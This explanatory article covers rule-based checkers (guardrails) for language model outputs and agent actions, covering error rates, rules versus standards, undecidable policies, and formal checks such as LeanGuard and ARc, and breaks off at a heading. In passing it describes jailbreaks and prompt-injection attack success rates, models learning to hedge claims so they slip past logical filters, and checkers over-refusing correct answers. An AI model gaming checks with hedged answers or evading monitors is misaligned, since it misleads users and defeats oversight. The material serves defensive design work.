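# Rule-based checkers for language model outputs: how strict to make them, and what each setting costs

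## What a checker does and the two ways it can be wrong

A rule-based checker is a component outside a language model that tests the model's input or output against a written set of facts, rules or principles, called its policy. It then passes, changes or blocks the text. Vendors and researchers mostly call it a "guardrail" or "guard". Companies install checkers because a model that answers most questions correctly will still get some wrong, and you can't tell from its wording that an answer is wrong. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025, since revised) gives the example of an airline chatbot that promises a refund the airline does not owe, which creates legal risk for the airline and makes the customer trust it less.

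*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes the setup formally. A model M takes a prompt x and produces an output y. A checker G takes y and produces the text that the user receives, y′ = G(M(x)). The checker enforces a policy function π, which equals 1 for text that complies and 0 for text that does not. Because G is separate from M, an operator can tighten it, replace it or switch it off without changing the model.

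That separateness distinguishes checking from training a model to behave, and developers usually do both. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies and also runs separate classifiers over their outputs. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for the actions of AI agents, makes the usual argument for adding a checker, which is that it requires no retraining and catches mistakes the trained model still makes. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of checkers against jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training), notes that such an attack succeeds only if it gets past both the model's training and the checker. Over-refusal, meaning a final response that declines or needlessly limits a harmless request, can come from either the model or the checker, and the user usually cannot tell which.

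### Where the checker sits

Checks can run before or after the model, or around the actions of an agent (a model that can use software tools). Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four points where checks can run: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output.

A passenger tells an airline's chatbot that their flight operated but staff denied them boarding, and asks whether they are eligible for a refund. An input check first looks for abuse or attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, and finds none. The chatbot then proposes to look up the booking, and a second check tests that action. Checks on actions need different information from checks on text. *AgentTrust* gives the example of a command that erases every file on a machine. Llama Guard, a widely used content classifier, would judge the command by the words around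 it, but the important fact is that the command can't be undone. When the booking record comes back, a third check can remove personal details before the record reaches the model. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents, includes such a check. The model then drafts its answer, "Yes, if you were denied boarding you are eligible for a refund," and an output check compares the draft with the airline's refund policy.

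In *EffGen*, each check returns a decision to allow or deny, a reason, and sometimes a rewritten text. The checks run in sequence and stop at the first denial. Microsoft's checks can block the text or, for models but not yet for agents, only attach a note to it. When a checker blocks an answer, the user typically gets a stock reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that."

An and colleagues ran this question and answer through their checker, which rejected the answer even though it was correct. The airline's document says early on that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions later. The checker applied its rules faithfully, but the automatic translation of the document into logic had made the general rule absolute, so that rule contradicted the exception for denied boarding.

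### The main kinds

The simplest checkers search text for listed words or for patterns, such as the format of a payment card number. A formal check translates the policy into logical rules and the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and premises. In both cases, the written rule determines the verdict once the text is in a form the rule applies to.

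Three other kinds depend on machine learning. A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to separate violations from acceptable text. It usually produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a text counts as a violation. A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether a text breaks a policy. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a language model checks each response before it goes out against two written lists for that agent, one of what its responses may contain and one of what they may not. A policy-following checker is a model trained specifically to apply whatever policy accompanies the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one and suggests that a video game forum might supply a rule about posts that discuss cheating, while a review site might supply one about fake reviews.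 *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents another, built for agents, that accepts policies of 1 to 100 rules and returns the identifiers of the rules the agent broke.

Wang and colleagues reserve the label "rule-based" for fixed rules and patterns. In a wider sense, learned checkers are rule-based too, because people wrote the rules and only their application is learned. A reviewer can still compare a verdict with the written policy and judge it wrong. The trained classifier is the type connected least directly to that policy. OpenAI explains that the classifier never receives the policy as input. People followed the policy when they labelled the thousands of training examples, and the classifier infers the policy's boundaries from their labels. If the policy changes, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

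This matters a lot when the policy is new. Feng and colleagues tested several checkers on DynaBench, a set of cases that come with their own written policies. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which was trained on fixed categories of harm, caught 2.25% of the violations, while DynaGuard-8B, a policy-following checker of the same size, caught 68.91%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a stricter test to image checkers. It keeps the image the same, switches to a policy that reverses the correct verdict, and gives credit only if the checker gets both verdicts right. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-following model on the risks they were trained for.

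### Counting the errors

Every kind of checker can go wrong in two ways. It can reject an acceptable input or output (a false block), or it can pass an unacceptable one (a missed violation). The table uses invented numbers for a checker that handles 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are violations. Many operators would be pleased to have its error rates.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
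| Violations | 950 (caught) | 50 (missed violations) | 1,000 |
| Acceptable outputs | 9,990 (false blocks) | 989,010 (rightly passed) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The catch rate is the share of violations that the checker blocks, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false block rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that are violations. Here it is 950 of 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten blocked outputs are acceptable.

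Most of this checker's blocks are wrong because of the base rate, the share of all items that really are violations, rather than any particular flaw in the checker. Acceptable outputs outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so blocking a small fraction of them produces far more false blocks than correct ones, even if the checker catches nearly every violation. For even half of its blocks to be right, the checker would have to cut its false block rate to a little under 0.1%, about a tenth of its current rate. Accuracy hides this problem. The checker judges about 99.0% of outputs correctly, but a checker that passed everything would judge about 99.9% correctly.

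Precision figures in research papers can be much higher than a checker's precision on real traffic, because a test set can contain a far larger share of violations. Judging from the scores that Feng and colleagues report, about half of the DynaBench cases are violations. DynaGuard-8B had a precision of 88% on DynaBench, and its false block rate, calculated from its scores, was about 9%. If it caught the same share of violations and kept the same false block rate, but only one output in 1,000 were a violation, its precision would fall below 1%.

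Papers often combine precision and catch rate into a single number called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the catch rate. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so a checker needs both to be high to get a good F1. On DynaBench, every case Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged was a violation, which gave it 100% precision, but it flagged so few cases that its F1 was 4.4%. The checker in the table has the opposite weakness, low precision, and its F1 is 16%. F1 doesn't count the acceptable outputs that a checker correctly passes, and it changes with the base rate, so the catch rate and the false block rate are better for comparing checkers across different traffic.

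Both numbers are necessary because a checker can do very well on one and badly on the other. Kumar and colleagues tested commercial products separately on attacks and on harmless prompts. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had a class-weighted F1 score of 1.000 on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but 0.010 on one of the sets of attacks. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks, but 0.112 on a popular collection of ordinary prompts. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product, and the versions they tested are now old. An operator can usually trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies, even precisely defined ones, no checker can eliminate both.

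### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

The term "false positive" can have opposite meanings in research on checkers. Papers on harmful content treat a flag as the "positive" result, as a medical test does with a disease. Feng and colleagues state that violations are positive, and for Kumar and colleagues a false positive is safe content that the checker rejects. Papers on fact checking may do the reverse. An and colleagues count a verdict of "Valid" as positive, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the checker approves.

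| Term in the paper | Where a flag is positive | Where an approval is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | False block | Missed violation |
| False negative | Missed violation | False block |
| Recall | Catch rate | Share of acceptable items passed |
| Precision | Share of blocks that are right | Share of approvals that are right |

When An and colleagues claim a "near-zero false positive rate," they mean that their checker almost never approves a faulty answer. A reader from content moderation would think it almost never blocks a good one. In their main test, the checker at its strictest setting wrongly approved 10 of 558 faulty answers, a false positive rate of 1.8% in their sense and a catch rate of 98.2%. It also withheld approval from 962 of 1,131 correct answers, so if an operator blocked everything the checker did not approve, the false block rate would be 85%. The researchers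 acknowledge this. They intend unapproved answers to be revised or sent to a human agent, and they consider a wrong approval a much more serious error in regulated industries.

An and colleagues' headline measure, soundness, needs similar care because it depends on the base rate of violations as well as on the checker. Soundness is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They chose it because operators asked how likely any given request was to receive a wrong approval. In the traffic of the first table, an operator with no checker would have a soundness of 99.9%, since only 1,000 outputs in a million are violations. A checker that approved nothing would reach 100%, so they also report recall. The terms "false block" and "missed violation" each have the same meaning in both literatures, and later figures use them wherever the source allows.

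### Delay, money and lost detail

A checker can delay the user even when its verdict is right. *PolicyShiftGuard* notes that checks often run on the critical path between a request and its result. Kuamr and colleagues measured average delays from about 0.04 seconds for a small classifier to almost 9 seconds for a large general model that reasoned step by step before its verdict. The formal check that An and colleagues describe makes three model calls for each answer and takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. Newer designs have reduced the delay for learned checkers. *Jev-Guard* (2026) averages 58 milliseconds for a verdict, and 240 milliseconds when it must first find the applicable policy in a larger collection. When used to allow or block an agent's actions, it took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a model judge.

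Checking costs money for computing and for human work. OpenAI says that in some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all the computing it used. An and colleagues needed several hours of human work to correct the logical version of one airline's refund policy, but an operator can reuse the result for every later check.

The last drawback is harder to measure. Kuamr and colleagues define it as the average drop in usefulness from the model's original output to the checker's output, on whatever scale suits the application. Suppose the airline's checker couldn't confirm the answer about denied boarding and replaced it with a statement that refunds depend on the circumstances. The new answer would break no rule, and the checker would have blocked nothing, so neither error rate would show that the passenger had lost the one detail that mattered.

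## Deciding which requirements can be written as rules

An operator usually starts with a requirement in ordinary words, such as "the chatbot must not promise refunds the airline doesn't owe." Before a checker can enforce it, someone has to turn it into a test for a particular text or action. This works well for some requirements, but others lose much of their meaning. Legal scholars have long argued about the same problem, and their vocabulary is useful here.

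### Rules and standards

A rule fixes in advance what counts as a violation, while a standard names an aim and leaves whoever applies it to work out what the aim requires in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards, and either can be simple or complex. In an example from Schauer (1991), *Rules and the Rule of Law*, a police officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour is applying a rule, and one whose instructions are to "ensure safe driving" is applying a standard.

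Schauer, a legal philosopher who gives the same account at length in *Playing by the Rules*, also explains that rules go wrong because every rule generalizes, and the generalization only roughly fits the rule's purpose. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover bears or pigs. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in a situation its writers didn't imagine.

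Suppose the airline writes its refund requirement as a rule that blocks any answer containing the words "eligible for a refund." The rule blocks the correct answer to the passenger whom staff denied boarding. It passes "the money will be back on your card by Friday," which may promise money the airline doesn't owe. These are a false block and a missed violation, even though the checker applied the rule correctly both times. A better model or a different threshold would not help, because the error is in the rule. The airline could add exceptions, but these can contradict the general rule, as they did when An and colleagues translated a real airline's policy into logic. Or it could write a standard that blocks any answer that would lead the passenger to expect money the airline doesn't owe. That matches the requirement's purpose, but someone or something has to judge what each passenger would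 expect.

Schauer notes that correcting an over-inclusive rule seems to claim less authority than correcting an under-inclusive one. Admitting a guide dog despite a "no dogs" rule only narrows the rule, while turning away a pig extends it to a case its author never mentioned. Similarly, a reviewer who releases a wrongly blocked answer only narrows a rule. A reviewer who blocks an answer that no written rule covers is extending the rules, and will find the decision harder to defend to the user.

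### Why rigid rules can be worth their errors

The usual case for rules is practical. Developers can predict what a rule will block, and an auditor can rerun it on the same text, get the same verdict and point to the line responsible. A good rule takes work to write but almost none to apply, whereas a person or a capable model has to judge each case when applying a standard. This difference is large for a chatbot that gives a million answers a month.

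Schauer thinks people often overstate predictability and relies more on two other arguments. The first is that following a rule can lead to fewer mistakes overall. Discretion to depart from a rule helps only if whoever has it uses it well, and people who try to avoid silly results sometimes misjudge what is silly. A procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions is better than one that makes ten, even if some of the six look absurd and anyone with discretion would have avoided them. The second argument is about who has the authority to decide. The airline's managers decide who gets a refund, but if the checker can make its own exceptions, that decision moves to whichever model runs the checker.

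The error count depends on how well models apply standards, and legal research offers some evidence on this. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The court must choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to a car accident. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a rule selects the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in every case under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so in 52% of cases.

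That comparison is less favourable to the model than it looks, because the experimenters counted only one outcome as correct under the standard, the law of the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran point out that judges who chose differently may have been using the discretion that a standard gives them. For someone building a checker, the result suggests that a model may apply even a standard rigidly, settling on one reading and using it every time. Their earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2026), concludes that language models may be usable as judges only where rules apply mechanically and a social consensus supports applying them that way.

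Newer models look less rigid. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases and had lawyers write three judgments for each: the one the court gave, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that argued from unsupported legal grounds. On 128 of the cases, they then measured which of the three judgments a model's outcome was closest to.

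| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid application | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.6 mostly weighed the circumstances. Its errors tended to be too rigid, but there were only eight. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, more often erred by relying on grounds the law did not support. Sentencing is very different from checking a chatbot, but an operator who plans to have a small, cheap model apply a standard should expect some verdicts with no basis in the policy.

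### Policies that no checker can enforce exactly

Suppose everyone agrees on precisely which outputs a policy forbids. For some policies, a checker will still make errors however well its developers build it. Amer, Kinczel and Long prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, with everything else permitted. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, block or pass. They define three properties:

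- A **sound** guard blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce.
- A **permissive** guard passes every permitted output.
- An **exact** guard does both.

Soundness alone is easy, since a guard that blocks everything is sound. Permissiveness alone is just as easy. Whether one guard can have both properties depends on whether the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given text is forbidden. Theorem 1 covers models that can emit any finite string. For such a model, every decidable policy has an exact guard and no undecidable policy does. Any guard for an undecidable policy will misjudge infinitely many outputs. The proof is short:

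1. If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the guard, and that guard is exact.
2. Now suppose someone has an exact guard, and take any text. The guard needs a prompt to go with the text, so try every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until the model produces that text. The search always ends, because the model can emit any string.
3. Run the guard on that prompt and text. Because the guard is exact, it blocks the text if the policy forbids it and passes it otherwise. Steps 2 and 3 together make an algorithm that decides the policy. An exact guard can therefore exist only if the policy is decidable.
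4. Finally, suppose a guard for an undecidable policy were wrong about only finitely many texts. Someone could list those texts and reverse the verdict on each, and the corrected procedure would decide the policy, which is impossible. The guard must therefore be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it is sound, all of these errors are false blocks. If it is permissive, they are all missed violations.

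A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy because a program can read the text once and report whether any phrase occurs. The same is true of patterns that take some account of neighbouring words.

Policies about what a program does when it runs are usually undecidable. Suppose a policy forbids any program that ever deletes customer records. For any program P, we can write a new program that simulates P, without carrying out any of P's actions, and then deletes the records. The new program breaks the policy exactly when P finishes. A checker that was always right could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it.

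Truth is also undecidable, even for statements about whole numbers that use only addition and multiplication. A checker that rejected exactly the false statements could be used to list all the true ones, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows no program can do.

Narrower versions of these policies can be decidable. An algorithm can prove or disprove any statement about whole numbers that uses only addition. A checker can find out whether a program deletes records within its first thousand steps by running those steps in isolation. The airline's refund conditions are easy to compute from a complete booking record, but it is harder to work out what a freely worded answer claims.

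The theorem has less force in practice than its title suggests. Deployed models stop at a maximum length, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite, and an impossibly large lookup table could in principle serve as an exact guard. The theorem also gives no lower bound on average error, because the infinitely many mistakes could all fall on texts that almost never occur. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* shows this with a guard that uses a finite set of texts covering more than 99.9% of expected traffic. It passes the permitted texts in the set and blocks everything else, so it never misses a violation, and the chance that it blocks an acceptable output is below 0.1%. Someone would still have to establish which texts in the set are permitted, and no single algorithm can do that for an undecidable policy.

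A low average error offers little protection against people who look for the checker's mistakes. If attackers make a share α of requests, obtain a forbidden output with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. In a hypothetical example, if one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is at least 50 cents per request, however accurate the checker is on ordinary traffic.

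The theorem is most useful as a guide to wording requirements. Where a policy depends on meaning or effect, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends replacing "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Many operators will have problems before undecidability matters, because they lack the precisely defined set of forbidden outputs that the proof assumes.

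### Stopping actions instead of judging text

Exact enforcement is possible when the violation is an action. A monitor can check each action as a program runs and block any on a forbidden list, whereas a guard that reads the program in advance has to predict what it will do. Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that the monitor prevents every listed action and never stops a program that attempts none of them. This guarantee requires that someone has listed the harmful actions and that the monitor sees every action and can stop it in time. It does not cover ordinary actions with harmful content, such as an agent sending an email that contains a false promise. To catch those, the monitor has to judge the text.

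Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a monitor of this type for agents that use software tools. People write the policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. When the agent proposes a tool call, LeanGuard holds it and collects the relevant facts from the company's own records. An agent can't get a refund through by claiming that the customer has already agreed, because text in the conversation or in a tool's response doesn't count as evidence. LeanGuard allows the call only if all of these conditions hold:

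- at least one permission covers the call;
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it;
- no prohibition applies;
- every check ran without an error, so missing data leads to a denial.

Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can allow an agent to cancel a flight only after looking up its details. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy.

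LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with it they carried out none. They completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when it only refused forbidden calls. When it also told the agent which rule the call had broken and how to fix the call, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without LeanGuard. In a separate replay of the denials, Lean searched for a small correction to the call and proved it acceptable in 88 of the 252 cases where the call's values were at fault.

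LeanGuard enforces the written policy exactly, but the policy can still suit its purpose poorly. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks require changes. The rule was precise but far too broad for most of these businesses. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, their success rate barely changed (75.1% and 75.3%).

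A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules from the written policies and people corrected them, but the proof would not detect any remaining mistakes in translation. The rules also covered only the parts of each policy that concern tool calls. LeanGuard does not check what the agent tells the customer. Attacks that did harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. Such a monitor could stop an airline's agent from paying a refund that isn't due, but not from promising one.

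### How many written rules have a control behind them

People often write requirements without knowing whether anything will enforce them. Yan (2026) studied this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*. Developers give the agent instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads and interprets. They can also configure built-in controls, such as a "deny" rule that blocks a command before it runs. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules and look for a built-in control that matched each one. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages.

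Under the strict standard, where the control had to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of the security rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Looser standards gave 14% to 17%. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match, because a deny rule can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" does not, because the controls can't inspect what a commit contains. Partial matches failed for four reasons:

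- The rule has a condition that the control can't express, such as running a publishing command "only when cutting a release."
- The rule concerns content, while the control sees only commands, file paths and web domains.
- The rule depends on meaning or on the state of a system, for example that one program may read a certain value but never change it.
- The rule restricts where data may flow.

A rule's wording did not reliably predict whether it had a control. By the model's looser count, 23% of rules with "never" had one, compared with 19% of those with "do not" and 7% of those with "must."

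The 4.4% figure counts only controls that Claude Code offers without extra code, so it is not an estimate of how many requirements could become exact rules. A team can write its own controls. For example, a script could block publishing unless a trusted record shows that a release is under way, much as LeanGuard consults company records. Some teams may already have such scripts, which Yan did not look for. The search also relied on words like "must" and "never," and found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files. The study does show that enforcing a prohibition takes separate work from writing it in plain language, and that the file doesn't show whether anyone has done that work.

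### True statements that mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that rules for checking truth and logic can miss misleading statements. A statement can follow validly from true premises and still lead readers to believe something the premises do not support. In their example, the only known fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Each statement in the table follows from it.

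| Step in logic | Statement that follows | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A, so A or B | Tariffs will rise for France or some other European countries | Other countries may face a rise |
| A, so A and A | Tariffs for France will rise, and tariffs for France will rise | There will be two rises |
| A, so if B then A | If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will rise | If interest rates fall, tariffs won't rise |
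| A, so if not A then B | If tariffs for France don't rise, French goods will flood the market | If tariffs rise, there will be no flood |
| A, so possibly A | Tariffs for France may rise | They may not rise |

The inferences in the last column come from established findings in linguistics and cognitive science. However, this is a position paper with no experiment and no estimate of how often such statements occur. Few chatbots will state the same fact twice or attach an irrelevant condition to it, but they are more likely to add "possibly". Suppose the airline's policy clearly entitles a passenger to a refund and the chatbot replies, "You may be eligible for a refund." A checker that tests only whether the answer follows from the policy will pass it, and the passenger may not bother to claim. Having a model revise its answers until they pass encourages this kind of hedging, because weaker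 claims are easier to prove. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that automated systems could learn to produce valid but misleading claims that get past logical filters.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called "claim expansion." A language model lists the inferences that readers would probably draw from a statement, a solver checks each one against the known facts, and the statement's score is the share that pass. This would lower the score of the hedged refund answer, but it would also penalize some honest answers. For example, if all anyone knows is that interest rates may rise, then "rates may rise" is a fair statement. Readers would reasonably infer that rates may not rise, but that doesn't follow from the known fact in formal logic, so the statement loses points. Chan and colleagues use nearly the same example to criticize a rival proposal, but the criticism also applies to their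 own.

A narrower test might avoid this. In every row of the table, the misleading statement contains no more information than the original fact, and usually less. A checker could remove the "may," the "or" or the "if" from an answer and use the solver to check whether the plainer version also follows from the policy. If it does, the chatbot should give the plainer version. This test would catch "you may be eligible" when the passenger is eligible, and allow it when the policy doesn't determine whether they are. It would not catch other misleading answers, such as one that omits a deadline, and an operator would need to measure its false blocks before relying on it.

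So the argument is a sound objection to a checker that approves any answer with a valid derivation, but not to using logic to reject answers that contradict the policy.

### Sorting a list of requirements

An operator can sort requirements into exact rules, tolerated error rates and human judgement by working through these steps for each one.

1. **Write the purpose next to the requirement.** Then draft the simplest rule that might serve it, and look through real conversations for acceptable cases that the rule would block and violations that it would pass. If there are many of either, the rule is a poor substitute for the purpose, however exactly a checker can apply it.
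2. **Separate actions from words.** "Don't give refunds that aren't due" covers both paying a refund and promising one. Where the harm is a tool call, the facts are in trusted records and every call passes through the monitor, write an exact rule.
3. **For words, ask whether form alone settles the matter.** A banned phrase or the format of a card number can be an exact rule. People can get around such rules by rephrasing, so an operator who cares about the meaning also needs the next step.
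4. **If the verdict depends on meaning, truth or effect, write a tolerated error rate.** State the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable false block rate, the traffic and the kind of attacker they apply to, and who reviews the mistakes.
5. **Leave a requirement to people if informed reviewers disagree about clear descriptions of cases, or if someone must have authority to make exceptions.** Schauer's account of how American judges treat legal rules is a workable default for them: follow the written rule unless a reason to depart from it is obvious without a search.

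The table applies the steps to the airline. The error rates are invented.

| Requirement | Written as | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay refunds that aren't due | Exact rule on an action | Deny the payment call unless the booking record meets a listed refund condition |
| Don't display full card numbers | Exact rule on form | Block any text that matches the card number format |
| Don't promise refunds that aren't due | Tolerated error rate | Catch at least 98% of false promises and block at most 3% of correct answers, measured on a monthly sample and a set of attacks |
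| Don't leave an entitled passenger in doubt | Tolerated error rate | Flag "may be eligible" when the policy supports "are eligible" |
| Treat bereaved passengers with compassion | Human judgement | Send the request to an employee who can approve a refund outside the policy |

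## Checking facts and policy claims with formal logic

A formal check is the strictest way to test an answer like the airline's refund promise, because it approves the answer only if a solver can prove it from the written policy. It therefore rarely approves wrong answers, but it also fails to approve many right ones. The best-documented example is Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which An and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services (AWS). ARc is the checker that rejected the correct answer about denied boarding.

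### How ARc reaches a verdict

ARc translates the policy document into logic once, in advance, and then translates each answer as it arrives.

1. A language model reads the document passage by passage. It defines variables, such as whether a visit falls in the low season, and writes rules that connect them. If a rule has a syntax error, the model sees the error and tries again.
2. ARc merges the passages into one set of rules. Two passages may have different names for the same thing, so it also merges variables whose descriptions are close in meaning.
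3. People can inspect the rules, in logic or in templated English, and test them on sample questions. This step is optional.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (what the answer claims).
5. A solver compares the three translations by meaning, so two that look different can still agree. The confidence in a pair of P and C is the share of translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. By default, all three must agree.
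6. If they do, the solver tests the conclusion against the rules and the premise.

ARc then returns the first verdict in this table whose condition holds.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |
| Ambiguous translation | Too few translations agree |
| No translation | The policy has no variables that express the text |
| Impossible | P contradicts the rules |
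| Invalid | The rules and P prove that C is false |
| Valid | The rules and P prove C |
| Satisfiable | The rules and P prove neither C nor its opposite |

ARc has to check for a contradiction before it looks for a proof, because in classical logic anything can be proved from contradictory statements. If P contradicts the rules, a solver can prove both that the passenger gets a refund and that they don't.

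### A worked example

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five, but using any credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final amount the visitor spends. In ARc's notation, the low-season rule is `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, where `=>` means "if … then."

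A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough.

| Running total | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| After the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| After paying $15 of it with credits that cost $9 | – | $32.125 |
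| After 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor can get in with six cents to spare by buying three packs of credits. ARc returned "satisfiable" with two scenarios, one in which the visitor buys credits and enters, and one in which they buy none and can't enter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, both labeled the chatbot's answer valid. Both correctly stated that credits lower the discount, but they inferred that credits must therefore raise the price and never calculated the total.

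This is only one example, chosen by the developers, and newer models may well get it right. It shows the advantage of a solver, which considers every purchase the rules allow. It also shows that a bad answer can get a label as mild as "satisfiable". Most people would call the chatbot's reply wrong, so an operator who reads "satisfiable" as "probably fine" would mislead this visitor.

### Results on policy questions

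The main test, ConditionalQA-logic, uses questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under certain conditions. Its 563 items consist of 377 right answers and 186 wrong ones. An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by deleting a necessary condition or reversing the claim. They ran each item three times, which gave 1,131 decisions on right answers and 558 on wrong ones. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

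They compared ARc with several other methods. One is *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier formal check that has a language model translate a problem into logic several times, runs a theorem prover on each translation, and takes the most common result. ARc compares the translations themselves instead of the prover's results. The model judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the policy document in the prompt. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several sampled responses, and FACTS Grounding is a set of prompts for judging whether a document supports a response.

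| Method | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 75 (6.6%) | 1 (0.2%) | 1.3% |
| ARc, three of three agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 6.8% |
| ARc, single translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Model judge, three of three agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 7.6% |
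| Model judge with extended reasoning | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 (86.3%) | 118 (21.1%) | 10.8% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 991 (87.6%) | 274 (49.1%) | 21.7% |

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, prevented 17 wrong approvals but also lost 148 correct ones, about nine for each wrong approval prevented. LINC was even stricter, partly because it often failed to produce usable logic. It reached no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for ARc.

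The model judge with extended reasoning approved nearly four times as many right answers as ARc did, and the share of its approvals that were wrong was only slightly higher. That small difference could be chance, since ARc's ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four distinct items. The difference in missed violations is much clearer, as the judge passed 8.8% of the wrong answers and ARc passed 1.8%.

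Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. At these rates, ARc would approve about 142 right answers and 1 wrong one, while the judge would approve about 522 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Whether 380 more right approvals justify three or four more wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch than those in these altered answers.

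### What "99%" measures

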